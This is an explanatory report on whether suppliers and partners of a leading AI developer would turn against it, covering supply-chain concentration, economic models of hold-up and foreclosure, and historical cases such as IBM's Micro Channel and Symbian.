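# Whether a dominant AI developer's partners and suppliers turn against it

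## What does a leading AI developer depend on, and what would count as withdrawing support?

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and sells access to them. The leading developer is the one whose models are the most capable, or the most used, at a given time. It relies on other organisations for much of what it needs, including chips, data centre space, electricity and funding. It also sells partly through other organisations, and it needs governments to let it operate. Some of these organisations build their own AI models, and others fear depending on a single supplier, so they may have a reason to hold back a developer that pulls far ahead. However, partners also want to sell a far better model. How much harm these organisations could do depends on who they are and how quickly the developer could replace them.

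Some AI developers depend on outside firms much more than others do. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) divides the AI supply chain into infrastructure, models and applications. Google operates at every level. It runs data centres, designs some of its own chips, trains the Gemini models and controls the Android phone system, so other firms have little leverage over it. In May 2025, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, relied largely on computing infrastructure and sales channels that outsiders controlled.

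### From the lithography machine to the customer

The chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. It shipped 48 of them in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, and a current model costs roughly $180 million. ASML's own history is the only guide to how long a replacement would take. Thirteen years passed between its first pre-commercial EUV tools in 2006 and commercial chip production in 2019. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses the late 2030s as the baseline for any forecast of a Chinese equivalent. An executive at Zeiss, the German company that is the sole supplier of the optics, told Bloomberg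 TV that China would need about 15 years, as Kyriasoglou and Engle reported in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*. Zeiss has a financial interest in the monopoly, but analysts at the bank UBS also expect China to need at least a decade.

A leading AI developer also depends on chip fabrication. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, held 72.5% of that contract market in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares include old and simple chips, and fewer companies can make the most advanced ones. SMIC has no EUV machines, and China's most advanced production is still at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC reached in 2018. Even TSMC cannot add capacity quickly. It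 had nearly 20 plant projects under way in October 2026, but new 3-nanometre plants were not due until 2027 and 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside it. Three firms make it: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. A Chinese company, CXMT, has become the fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the broader type of memory that includes HBM. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) quotes an analyst who considers it a matter of time before CXMT joins the big three. The leading memory makers' main new plants will not start production until 2028. Buyers are competing for supply rather than negotiating over price, according to an analyst at the market tracker Counterpoint Research cited in IT之家's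 *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

A single chip designer, Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the computation, according to market shares the economist Akimitsu (2026) compiled for the whole supply chain in *Artificial Intelligence*. Substitutes already exist, since Google sells its own chips to other data-centre operators. To change designer, a developer would have to adapt its software and wait for deliveries. But the new chips would very probably depend on the same suppliers as the old ones. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working unit, and the same three firms supply the memory.

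Electricity is a different kind of bottleneck because no company has a monopoly on it. According to Akimitsu, a typical new American power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years. A developer that loses a data centre with a working connection may wait a long time for another.

Compute consists of chips, data centres and electricity, and many developers rent it. The three large cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held 26%, 19% and 16% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). They also resell AI models, and some compete with the developers of those models. Smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave mainly rent out AI chips. Nine of these firms ranked among the 40 largest cloud providers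 in the second quarter, as ITPro reported in *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). A developer that needs a few thousand chips can therefore choose among many providers, but one that needs an entire new site has to queue for chips and power, so replacing lost compute takes years.

Customers and resellers are at the end of the supply chain. Large companies buy models directly, through a cloud provider's catalogue, or inside another firm's software. There are many of these customers, and they can switch quickly. IT departments are avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they can switch, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). Any single customer is therefore easy for the developer to replace, but also easy to lose.

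### Concentration along the chain

Economists often measure how few firms control a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). One squares each firm's percentage share and adds the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. The market for DRAM makes a convenient example. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives the shares as 38% for Samsung, 29% for SK hynix, 21% for Micron and 9% for CXMT:

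38² + 29² + 21² + 9² = 1,444 + 841 + 441 + 81 = 2,807

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, here about 3.6. US antitrust agencies treat markets with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu measured most of the AI supply chain on this scale. The table adds four results calculated from published market shares, including the cloud shares in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

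| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, by use | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud | 26% (Amazon) | about 1,340 | 7.5 | sum from ChannelNews |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 | Akimitsu |
| All DRAM | 38% (Samsung) | about 2,810 | 3.6 | sum from The Korea Times |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | Akimitsu |
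| Contract chipmaking | 72.5% (TSMC) | about 5,350 | 1.9 | sum from The Tribune |
| AI accelerators | 86% (Nvidia) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 | sum from Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 | Akimitsu |

The developers themselves are the least concentrated group in the chain, and this broad pattern would hold even if the individual rows were off by a fair amount. The top two rows are imperfect measures. The figure for models comes from one day of traffic in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. Its users have already chosen to shop around, and Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run without the maker's permission) drew about 66% of its traffic, so a count of all AI use could look quite different. The figure for cloud covers every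 kind of cloud service, of which AI makes up about a third, so it probably overstates the choice open to a developer that needs compute on the largest scale.

The makers of machines and chips, at the top of the table's supply chain, have the most power over the industry as a whole, but the suppliers closest to a developer are the most able to single it out. The table is therefore also not a ranking of threats to the leading developer. ASML sells machines to chipmakers, whose chips end up with every developer, so if it stopped shipping, the leader's rivals would suffer too. A cloud provider, by contrast, can cut off one tenant and keep the rest. Governments can target upstream products somewhat more narrowly than the suppliers can, because they can aim a control at a whole country. The United States did so in 2019, when it pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China.

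### A map of who supplies whom

Market shares don't show the ties between particular organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charts those ties from public documents. The researchers started with 36 model developers and searched the web month by month for partnerships, deals and investments from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship that the pages described. After cleaning, the data from more than 13,000 documents formed a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, confirming 45 in full and finding one error. They could no longer check the sources of the other four.

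Among companies, the best-connected 10% hold 80% of the ties. On the 10,000-point scale, the index is about 200 for the whole network, 360 for ties about models and 540 for ties about compute and hardware. The order matches the market-share figures. The scores are low because Cen and colleagues counted relationships regardless of size, so a contract worth billions counts as much as a small pilot project. They suggest that using revenue instead would probably give higher scores.

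Which company is most central depends on the measure. Google has the most ties, OpenAI is the best connected to other well-connected organisations, and Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps. TSMC ranks furthest upstream. This last ranking counts only who supplies whom, so US federal agencies, which appear in it as customers, rank near the bottom despite their power to forbid a sale.

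Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, though their measures are mixed. Inequality between organisations and the share of the top tenth have both grown, but so has the equivalent number of equal-sized organisations, which points the other way. Their analysis also drops relationships that have ended, so the map shows dependence but not withdrawals, although the public dataset keeps the ended relationships.

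### Who is in the lead

The lead in AI has changed hands quickly. According to a spring 2026 Axios account, OpenAI looked unstoppable until autumn 2025, when Google's Gemini models outperformed its own. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from business customers, thanks to a popular coding tool. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which soon ranked among the top models on key benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

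So two companies could claim to lead in the same month, one on test results and the other on business revenue. By July, Chinese developers were ahead of both in traffic on OpenRouter. Any claim that partners reacted to "the leader" has to specify the measure, preferably one that the partner would have cared about. A reseller watches sales, for example, while a defence ministry may care more about what the best model can do.

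Supply chains also take years to change, so when a lead lasts only months, a cloud provider that starts building up an alternative to today's leader may find that another company is ahead by the time the alternative is ready. This weakens the case for slow, costly steps against a particular company, but has little effect on the case for keeping several suppliers.

### The ladder of withdrawal

Withdrawal of support here means any step by which a partner gives a developer less than before. Six such steps, from mild to severe, cover most of what a partner can do:

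1. Diversify. The partner keeps the developer and adds others, so that none can dictate terms. Purchasing departments call this second-sourcing. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, expanded its customers' access to OpenAI's models in spring 2026.
2. Reprice. The partner asks for more money, a larger share of revenue or stricter conditions.
3. Ration. The developer gets less than it is willing to pay for, or gets it late.
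4. Fund a rival. Even a distant supplier can do this: ASML agreed in 2025 to invest €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral, for about 11% of the company. (Nothing about that deal suggests a move against a leader.)
5. Complain to the state. The partner asks a regulator, a ministry or a legislature to step in. Apple has reportedly used a friendlier form of this step in the memory shortage, lobbying the US government for leave to buy from CXMT.
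6. Terminate. The partner ends the contract or lets it run out. The second way attracts less notice. Reddit's agreements to license its users' posts to OpenAI and Google, for instance, expire in 2027, and either side could simply decline to renew.

The order is only a rough guide to the damage. Akimitsu uses a standard result from the economics of production, that a 1% rise in an input's price raises a product's total cost by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Doubling the price of an input therefore adds about 2% to the total cost if the input makes up 2% of it, and about 60% if it makes up 60%. Gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts and that China produces almost alone, is a small share of the cost, so only a cut-off would hurt. Compute is typically a developer's largest expense, according to Corrigan, so a cloud provider could do serious harm on the second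 step of the ladder without refusing service.

### Four tests for a provoked withdrawal

A partner may take any of these steps for reasons unrelated to the developer's lead. A withdrawal counts as provoked only if it would not have happened if the lead had been smaller. Nobody can observe what would have happened then, so one has to infer it from four things.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A reaction to a lead has to come after the gain in capability, or at least after the partner could see the gain coming. Announcement dates can mislead because companies may negotiate large contracts for months, so the decision may predate the lead that seems to explain it.

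Another test is whether partners' withdrawal grew as a developer's lead grew and eased as the lead shrank. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each led at some point in 2025 and 2026, so partners who were reacting to the lead itself should have shifted their resistance from one company to the next. A partner that remained reluctant to support the same developer throughout probably had some other grievance.

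How a supplier treats weaker developers is perhaps the best evidence of whether it is turning against the leader. If a cloud provider rations everyone, the leader's shortfall is little evidence that the provider is reacting to its lead. The leading developer is often among the largest buyers, so a general shortage can leave it with the largest absolute shortfall. The fair comparison is therefore the fraction of each developer's request that the supplier met.

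Last, a simpler cause, such as a shortage, the price, the terms of a contract, or politics, may explain the step just as well. When one does, the sensible conclusion is that the case does not show a provoked withdrawal. The lead may still have played a part, because a supplier that wanted to slow a competitor would have good reason to claim a shortage.

Two of the developments already described show how the tests work. Memory makers' revenue from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times that of a year earlier, mainly because prices rose. Makers of phones and laptops pay those prices too, so AI companies aren't being singled out, and the shortage is enough to explain the increase, since no sizeable new plants open before 2028. The IT departments that refuse long contracts are a slightly harder case, because they really are avoiding commitment to the strongest developers. But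 they refuse long contracts with all developers, and the reason they give is that the best model may change within months, so they are responding to how short any developer's lead is.

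## When does it pay a supplier or partner to withdraw?

A supplier that withdraws from a leading developer loses a good customer. It would normally do so only to gain something worth more than the lost business, such as protection against the developer taking over the supplier's market. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory before the AI industry existed, to explain printing contracts, telephone networks and wars.

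### Who depends on whom

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined one party's power over another as the other party's dependence on it. A party's dependence rises with how much it wants what the other provides, and falls with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. Power therefore varies from one relationship to another, so a developer may dominate its customers and still depend heavily on its cloud provider.

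If one developer's model pulls ahead, the cloud provider's customers start asking for it, so the provider depends more on the developer. But the developer also needs more compute to serve its new users, so it may depend more on the provider too. Emerson pointed out that equal dependence does not cancel power, because two parties that badly need each other can each pressure the other. A lead can therefore make the two companies more dependent on each other without much changing the balance of power between them.

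Emerson expected lopsided dependence to even out in one of four ways. The weaker party can come to care less about what the stronger one provides, or find another source of it. It can make the stronger party value the relationship more. Or the weaker parties can combine, so that the stronger one has no one else to deal with. One of Emerson's examples is a town with a single lender, where every home builder would welcome a second lender.

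Emerson's four responses don't include simply cutting off the stronger party, because a party that depends on another loses by breaking with it. On this account, a cloud provider worried about a leading developer would first add other developers' models to its catalogue. But Emerson drew mainly on research into small groups and gave no rule for predicting which of the four responses would happen, which depends on how much the weaker party would lose by each.

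### Hold-up after the money is spent

Dependence often begins with an investment that is hard to undo. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and buying it works out at another $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can plead hard times and cut its payment to just above that figure, and the owner will probably accept. The publisher has then captured almost

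$5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day

that the owner needed to recover the investment. Economists call this hold-up: using a partner's dependence, after it has committed itself, to extract better terms.

The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper that cannot print tonight loses tonight's sales, so the owner could invent a breakdown or a maintenance bill and demand more than $5,500, especially after noticing that the newspaper's profits had risen. Klein and colleagues thought this version might be more realistic. It is also the closest to a provoked withdrawal in AI. When a developer succeeds, its cloud provider can ask for more, and it may raise its price without wanting the developer to fail.

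Contracts give both sides only limited protection. A supplier can threaten to stop work even if it would eventually lose in court, because the delay alone would hurt the customer. Klein and colleagues gave the example of Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium and was still in litigation over them nearly three years later. Customers are better protected when they own what they depend on. Newspapers, which cannot delay printing, generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not.

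Hold-up gets worse as the number of indispensable partners grows. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef on a luxury yacht who could spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to the yacht's only customer, a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split gives the chef 240 ÷ 3 = 80, which is less than the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon, gets 240 ÷ 2 = 120 and learns the cuisine.

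An AI developer considering an expensive training run is in much the same position as the chef. If it will need a particular chip designer, a particular cloud provider and a government permit, each party can demand a share of the proceeds. If suppliers demand too much, there may be less to share. But Hart and Moore assumed that nobody could sign long-term contracts, and AI companies do sign them, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

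### When hurting a customer brings a gain

Hold-up explains why a partner might ask for more money, but not why it would want the developer to do worse. A partner normally wants that only if it competes with the developer. Google, for example, sells compute but also competes with its own Gemini models.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a company can hurt a competitor. The company can sell below cost until the competitor gives up, which loses money now in return for uncertain profits later. Or it can raise the competitor's costs, which makes the competitor sell less, so the company gains immediately even if the competitor survives. This second method may also be cheap. For example, a compulsory product standard can shut out competitors while costing almost nothing to a company that already meets it.

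The attack pays if it pushes up the market price by more than it pushes up the attacker's own average cost. In Salop and Scheffman's model, one dominant firm faces many small rivals, and the condition comes to

rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ rise in own average cost > 1 + ε ÷ [(1 − σ) × εₛ]

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity ε measures how strongly buyers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly the small rivals expand their output. For example, if σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and εₛ = 1, the right-hand side is 2, so the attack has to raise the rivals' costs by more than twice as much as the attacker's own. If buyers are more sensitive to price, that multiple has to be even larger.

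The model fits AI only loosely because the target is the leader rather than a small rival. A cloud provider with weaker models of its own gains from withdrawing only if the leader's customers come to it. If they go to a third developer, the provider has given up the leader's business and helped another competitor.

A supplier may also withdraw because a competitor of its customer persuades it to. Salop and Scheffman cite an American antitrust case in which Broadway-Hale, a chain of stores, allegedly induced suppliers to refuse to sell to Klor's, a competing shop. A rival AI developer could similarly pay a smaller cloud firm for exclusive use of a site that the leader needs. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from an ordinary sale to the highest bidder.

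Foreclosure is the more direct case, in which a supplier denies or degrades an input to a firm it competes with. It is not obviously profitable. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) begins with an objection from Chicago School economists that a company controlling an essential input can already collect the final market's whole monopoly profit through the input's price, so it gains nothing by shutting out an efficient buyer. By this reasoning, a cloud provider with unique capacity should rent it to the best developer in the world and take its profit through the price.

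Rey and Tirole reply that the supplier often can't collect the full profit because it can't commit to limiting its sales. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two firms buy the input and the profit on each unit is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Total profit is highest when the supplier sells 25 units to each firm, which earns 50 × 50 = 2,500. But once it has signed with one firm, it does better by quietly selling 37.5 units to the other, which cuts the profit on every unit from 50 to 37.5. Both firms expect this and refuse to pay the full price, so the supplier ends up selling about 33 units to each and earning about 2,222. If it sells to only one firm, or owns that firm, it can earn the full 2,500.

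A supplier is unlikely to refuse to sell altogether if buyers have even a poor alternative. Rey and Tirole find that a supplier that competes with its buyers will generally sell them a limited amount in that case, since they would otherwise buy the inferior substitute. Most AI developers have some other source of compute, so a cloud provider that wanted to favour its own models would be more likely to give them priority on new chips than to refuse to serve a competing developer.

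A supplier can also lose business merely because its customers suspect foreclosure. AT&T's equipment division sold heavily to the regional American telephone companies. By 1995 those companies were about to compete with AT&T in telecommunications, so they had reason to fear that the division would favour its parent, and they might have bought elsewhere. AT&T split the division off that year, and Rey and Tirole derive conditions under which such a split is more profitable. A cloud provider known for squeezing developers would risk losing customers in the same way.

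### A model of foreclosure in AI

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies foreclosure theory to inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. In the paper, the foreclosing firm is a developer that sells other companies access to its AI model and also runs an app that competes with theirs, as Anthropic does with its coding tool Claude Code. The paper is therefore relevant to why business customers might want to leave a leading developer.

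The model has a single developer and several identical app makers. Users choose among the apps by quality and price. An app's quality depends partly on its maker's own work and partly on the service it gets from the developer, such as speed and access to features. The developer decides how good that service is for each app. Better service costs the developer more, but app makers that get poor service may leave. Besanson shows that the developer serves its own app better than the others if

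α × M × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left-hand side is what the developer gains in its own app business. This gain increases with the importance of the developer's service to app quality (α), the profit margin on the developer's app (M), and, up to a point, that app's market share (S). Each competing app has a share s. The right-hand side is the access-fee income the developer puts at risk. It depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a given app maker is buying access (ρ), how readily app makers leave when service worsens (η), and their current service quality (q).

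The incentive therefore weakens when access is expensive and when app makers can easily leave. Besanson adds that software that spreads requests across several developers' models also weakens it. A widening lead probably strengthens the incentive, because it leaves app makers with fewer comparable models to move to.

Besanson also considers a developer that treats everyone equally while app makers are building on its model, then lets their service decline once moving would be expensive. This is hold-up again, and an app maker that sees it coming has a reason to use several models from the start. In another extension, the developer reserves its strongest model for chosen partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Claude Mythos Preview to about 12 partners. Besanson accepts that safety can justify such a restriction, and notes that Anthropic's partners included its competitors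 Google and Microsoft.

The paper's estimates for individual companies deserve less weight than its reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, Besanson puts the gap between the service a developer gives its own app and the service it gives others at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. For Anthropic's consumer business the figure is about 0.02, since most of the company's revenue comes from selling access. Besanson presents these as illustrations. But they don't seem to follow from the formula. With the paper's own values for Google, including 20 competing apps, the gap cannot exceed

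0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2625 − 0.0375 ≈ 0.05

whatever the market shares, since 0.2625 is the largest value that S × (1 − S + s) can take. A gap would also be weak evidence of hostility. With 20 equal competitors, at most one twenty-first of the left-hand side comes from making the other apps worse. The rest comes from making the developer's own app better.

The same trade-off applies one step up the supply chain. A cloud provider that considers squeezing a developer has to weigh the extra profit on its own models against the rent it would lose if the developer left. So the more a developer spends on compute, the more the provider loses by driving it away.

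### Acting before the balance shifts

A partner may also act because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because war destroys lives and resources, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because each side knows its own strength better than the other does and has an incentive to bluff, or because one side cannot be trusted to keep the bargain. Fearon explains preventive war by the second problem. A state attacks a rising neighbour because the neighbour cannot commit to being moderate once it is stronger, and growth in power alone does not explain the attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI.

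The same reasoning can apply to companies. Suppose a supplier and a developer have profits of 100 to share this year and 400 in later years. If the supplier threatens to leave now, it can force a settlement that gives it half of the total, but the dispute costs each side 50, so the supplier ends up with 250 − 50 = 200. If it waits, the developer will become strong enough to leave it only 10% of the later profits, or 40. Even if the developer gave it all of this year's profit, the supplier would get only 140, so it does better to threaten to leave now.

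Both would have been better off with 250 each and no fight. But the supplier knows that the developer would want to renegotiate as soon as it was stronger. If the shift in power were smaller, the two could reach a deal. With 30% of the later profits assured, for example, the supplier could get as much as 100 + 120 = 220 by waiting.

Unlike states, companies can protect themselves against this by going to court, though courts can be slow, and by owning shares in each other. A supplier with a stake in the developer keeps a claim on later profits even if it loses its bargaining power. Amazon's early investment in Anthropic gives it some of this protection. A minority stake doesn't give control, though, so the developer could still move its computing to another provider.

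The stronger side can also limit its own future power. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed that a monopolist can gain by arranging for competition to arrive later. In a made-up example, a product is worth 100 to a customer who must first spend 40 on setting it up. Once the customer has spent the 40, the monopolist can charge almost 100, so a customer who foresees this won't buy. If the monopolist has licensed a competitor in advance, and competition will keep the price at 50, the customer comes out 10 ahead and buys. Farrell and Gallini found that the monopolist benefits only if setup costs are large, because when they are small it can usually earn just as much without a commitment.

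Buyers usually arrange second-sourcing, but a seller can also arrange it by giving customers another company to buy from. A leading AI developer that sells its model through three cloud providers has not done this, because customers still depend on the developer for the model. It would have to license the model to another company or release the weights. Either step would reassure customers but give away part of the developer's lead.

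### A condition for withdrawal

A single inequality can bring most of this together. Let m be the profit the supplier loses by withdrawing, and V the loss it would suffer if the developer eventually displaced it. Let d be the reduction in the probability of displacement if the developer's supply really falls, and r the share of the lost supply that other suppliers replace. Withdrawal pays if

(1 − r) × d × V > m

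Suppose m = 30, V = 200 and d = 0.2. If nobody replaces the lost supply, the supplier gives up 30 to gain 0.2 × 200 = 40, so withdrawal pays. If others replace half of it, the gain falls to 20, which is less than the 30 given up. The break-even point is r = 0.25, so withdrawal is a mistake if others replace more than a quarter of the lost supply.

Timing also matters because the supplier loses m now, while V may be years away. If displacement would come in five years, and the supplier discounts the future at 10% a year, V is worth only about 124 today. The gain then falls to about 25, and withdrawal doesn't pay even if no one replaces the supplier.

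A larger lead can make withdrawal more or less attractive. It may raise V, since the developer becomes more dangerous, but it also raises m, since a better model is more profitable to host and resell. Suppose V doubles to 400 and nobody replaces the lost supply. The gain is then 80, so withdrawal pays if m has risen to 70 but not if it has risen to 90. A developer far enough ahead might also need much less compute to displace the supplier, which would reduce d.

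V differs greatly between suppliers. It is probably large for a cloud provider that sells its own AI models and close to zero for a maker of memory chips. A smaller cloud firm is in between, because the developer may one day build its own data centres. The formula also leaves out some costs and benefits. Customers the supplier wins from the developer reduce m, while damages for breach of contract and a reputation for unreliability increase it.

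The condition applies mainly to rationing and termination, the steps that sacrifice sales. A supplier that raises its price usually makes money, at least in the short run, so it has reason to do so even if it doesn't fear displacement. Adding a second developer to a catalogue also costs a partner little. Under the theory, then, partners have far more reason to take the mild steps than the severe ones, so a mild step is weak evidence that a partner wants to stop the leader.

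### Why each supplier would rather another one acted

Suppose the numbers above apply to each of two suppliers, and a withdrawal by either would cut the risk for both. A supplier gains 40 − 30 = 10 if it withdraws, but the full 40 if the other withdraws instead, so each would rather wait for the other to do it.

Game theory gives a rough estimate of how often both suppliers wait too long. If neither knows what the other will do, the stable outcome is for each to withdraw with a probability of 25%, because waiting is then worth 0.25 × 40 = 10, the same as acting. The chance that neither withdraws is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. With three suppliers, the chance that none withdraws rises to about 65%, so having more threatened suppliers can make it less likely that any of them acts.

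The problem is worse if no single supplier matters much. Suppose there are three suppliers. Each withdrawal reduces the risk by only 0.1, which is worth 20 to each supplier, but it still costs the supplier that withdraws 30.

| Other suppliers that withdraw | Payoff from withdrawing | Payoff from staying |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 30 | 40 |

In every row, a supplier gains 10 more by staying than by withdrawing. Yet each would gain 30 if all three withdrew and nothing if all three stayed. In practice the incentive to stay is even stronger, because the remaining suppliers can take over the business the others gave up, and the extra money they earn raises r.

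Suppliers could solve this by agreeing to act together, an example of Emerson's coalition. But suppliers that jointly refuse to serve one customer risk an antitrust suit like the one Klor's brought. A supplier with no substitute, such as ASML, doesn't need allies, although it sells too far up the supply chain to single out one developer. A government can solve the problem more easily, because a ban on sales binds every supplier under its control, so none of them loses business to another by complying. A supplier that fears the leader may therefore gain more by lobbying for a restriction than by refusing to sell.

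### Rationing in a shortage

In a shortage, a supplier loses almost nothing by turning a customer away. In the printing example, the owner was exposed because the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. If another publisher would also pay $5,500, the difference between the two prices is zero. A cloud provider with a waiting list can give a leading developer half the capacity it asks for and rent the rest to someone else at the same price, so m is close to zero.

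Almost any fear of displacement then satisfies the condition. With r = 0.5, the gain of 20, which previously fell short of the required 30, is now more than enough. Other suppliers also have little spare capacity, which makes replacement harder and probably lowers r. Holding back a competitor therefore costs a supplier least during a shortage. But a supplier with no hostile intent also has to ration its customers during a shortage, so rationing alone is very weak evidence of motive.

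Public data rarely show whether an AI service got worse because the developer lacked capacity or because it degraded the service deliberately. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, software developers complained that the previous version, Opus 4.6, had become worse. Some suspected the company of moving compute to its stronger Mythos model, and Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that either cause could produce the same pattern. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to send identical requests through different channels for months and allow for how busy the system was.

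Price is better evidence when it is available. A supplier gives up money if it rents capacity to a weaker developer for less than the leader offered, or leaves chips idle rather than rent them to the leader. It must want something in return, but not necessarily the leader's failure. A smaller cloud firm that earns most of its revenue from one developer may accept a lower price from another just to avoid depending on a single customer.

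## What have partners of dominant firms done in other industries?

Partners of dominant firms have usually stayed with them. In the famous cases where partners broke away, they already had a replacement or could buy or build one. Studies covering many firms find milder reactions, such as releasing fewer new products or putting more effort into another company's platform.

### Galbraith's countervailing power

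The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in a 1952 chapter, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), that strong sellers bring strong buyers into existence. A firm with market power earns extra profit, so its customers and suppliers have reason both to defend themselves and to seek a share of that profit. Galbraith called their response countervailing power. One example was the retail chain, which could set up its own source of supply, as Sears did, or promise all its business to one manufacturer in return for a lower price. More often, it kept manufacturers unsure whether they would get its next order.

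On this account, partners want a share of the leader's profits, so they don't want to ruin it. This is another reason to expect mild steps more than severe ones. Galbraith also thought countervailing power had limits. The weaker side has to be able to organise. America's thousands of small house builders had not managed to, so they paid high prices for materials. Buyers also lose their power when demand is strong, so AI developers would lose theirs in a shortage of compute.

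The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not explained why two powerful sides would eliminate monopoly profits rather than divide them. Later evidence supports a narrower version of Galbraith's idea. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) describes studies of medicines and hospital services in which large buyers got discounts from competing suppliers but not from monopolists.

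### Nine PC makers against IBM

By the mid-1980s many companies were building computers compatible with IBM's PC. Cards that added graphics or networking plugged into a bus, the set of connections that carries data between a card and the rest of the machine. Other manufacturers had freely copied IBM's existing design, the AT bus. In April 1987 IBM launched a new line, the PS/2, with a proprietary bus called Micro Channel. It could move 32 bits at a time, compared with 16 for the AT bus, but old cards didn't fit it, and IBM asked other manufacturers for high licence fees.

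In September 1988 nine of those manufacturers, led by Compaq and including Hewlett-Packard, announced a shared alternative called EISA. Like Micro Channel, it moved 32 bits at a time, but it also accepted the old cards. The nine withheld the adoption that Micro Channel needed to become the industry's standard. It never became the standard, and IBM discontinued the PS/2 in 1995. EISA didn't become the standard either. It sold mainly in servers, since most buyers of desktop computers were content with the AT bus. Intel's newer PCI design replaced all three from 1993.

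The nine companies lost very little by refusing IBM, because they could keep selling the machines their customers were already buying. They were also IBM's competitors as much as its partners. The licence fees and the incompatible cards explain their refusal well enough, so the case is weak evidence that they were reacting to IBM's lead.

### Phone makers and car makers

Ericsson, Motorola and Nokia acted against Microsoft before they depended on it. In June 1998 they joined the British firm Psion to found Symbian, which turned Psion's operating system for pocket computers into one for phones. They wanted to stop Microsoft from doing in phones what it had done in PCs, where manufacturers competed on price while Microsoft collected a fee on nearly every machine.

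The alliance worked for about a decade. Symbian ran most of the world's smartphones in the mid-2000s, and Microsoft never dominated the market. But Nokia grew much larger than the other founders, and in 2003 Motorola sold its shares in Symbian and released a phone that ran Windows. Nokia bought all of Symbian in 2008, after Apple and Google had entered the market. Google's Android then gained much the same position that the phone makers had feared Microsoft would gain. In 2011 Nokia gave up on Symbian and chose Microsoft's system for its main smartphones.

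The German car makers Audi, BMW and Daimler (the owner of Mercedes) made a similar move in 2015, when they agreed to pay Nokia €2.8 billion for HERE, one of the few businesses with detailed digital maps of most of the world. Automated driving would need such maps, and Google, the most obvious other source, was developing its own self-driving car. HERE kept selling to other car makers after the purchase, so the whole industry still had a second source. Even so, Volvo, Renault and General Motors adopted Google's software, and in 2023 Mercedes agreed to use Google's map data. Its stake in HERE probably helped Mercedes bargain over the terms.

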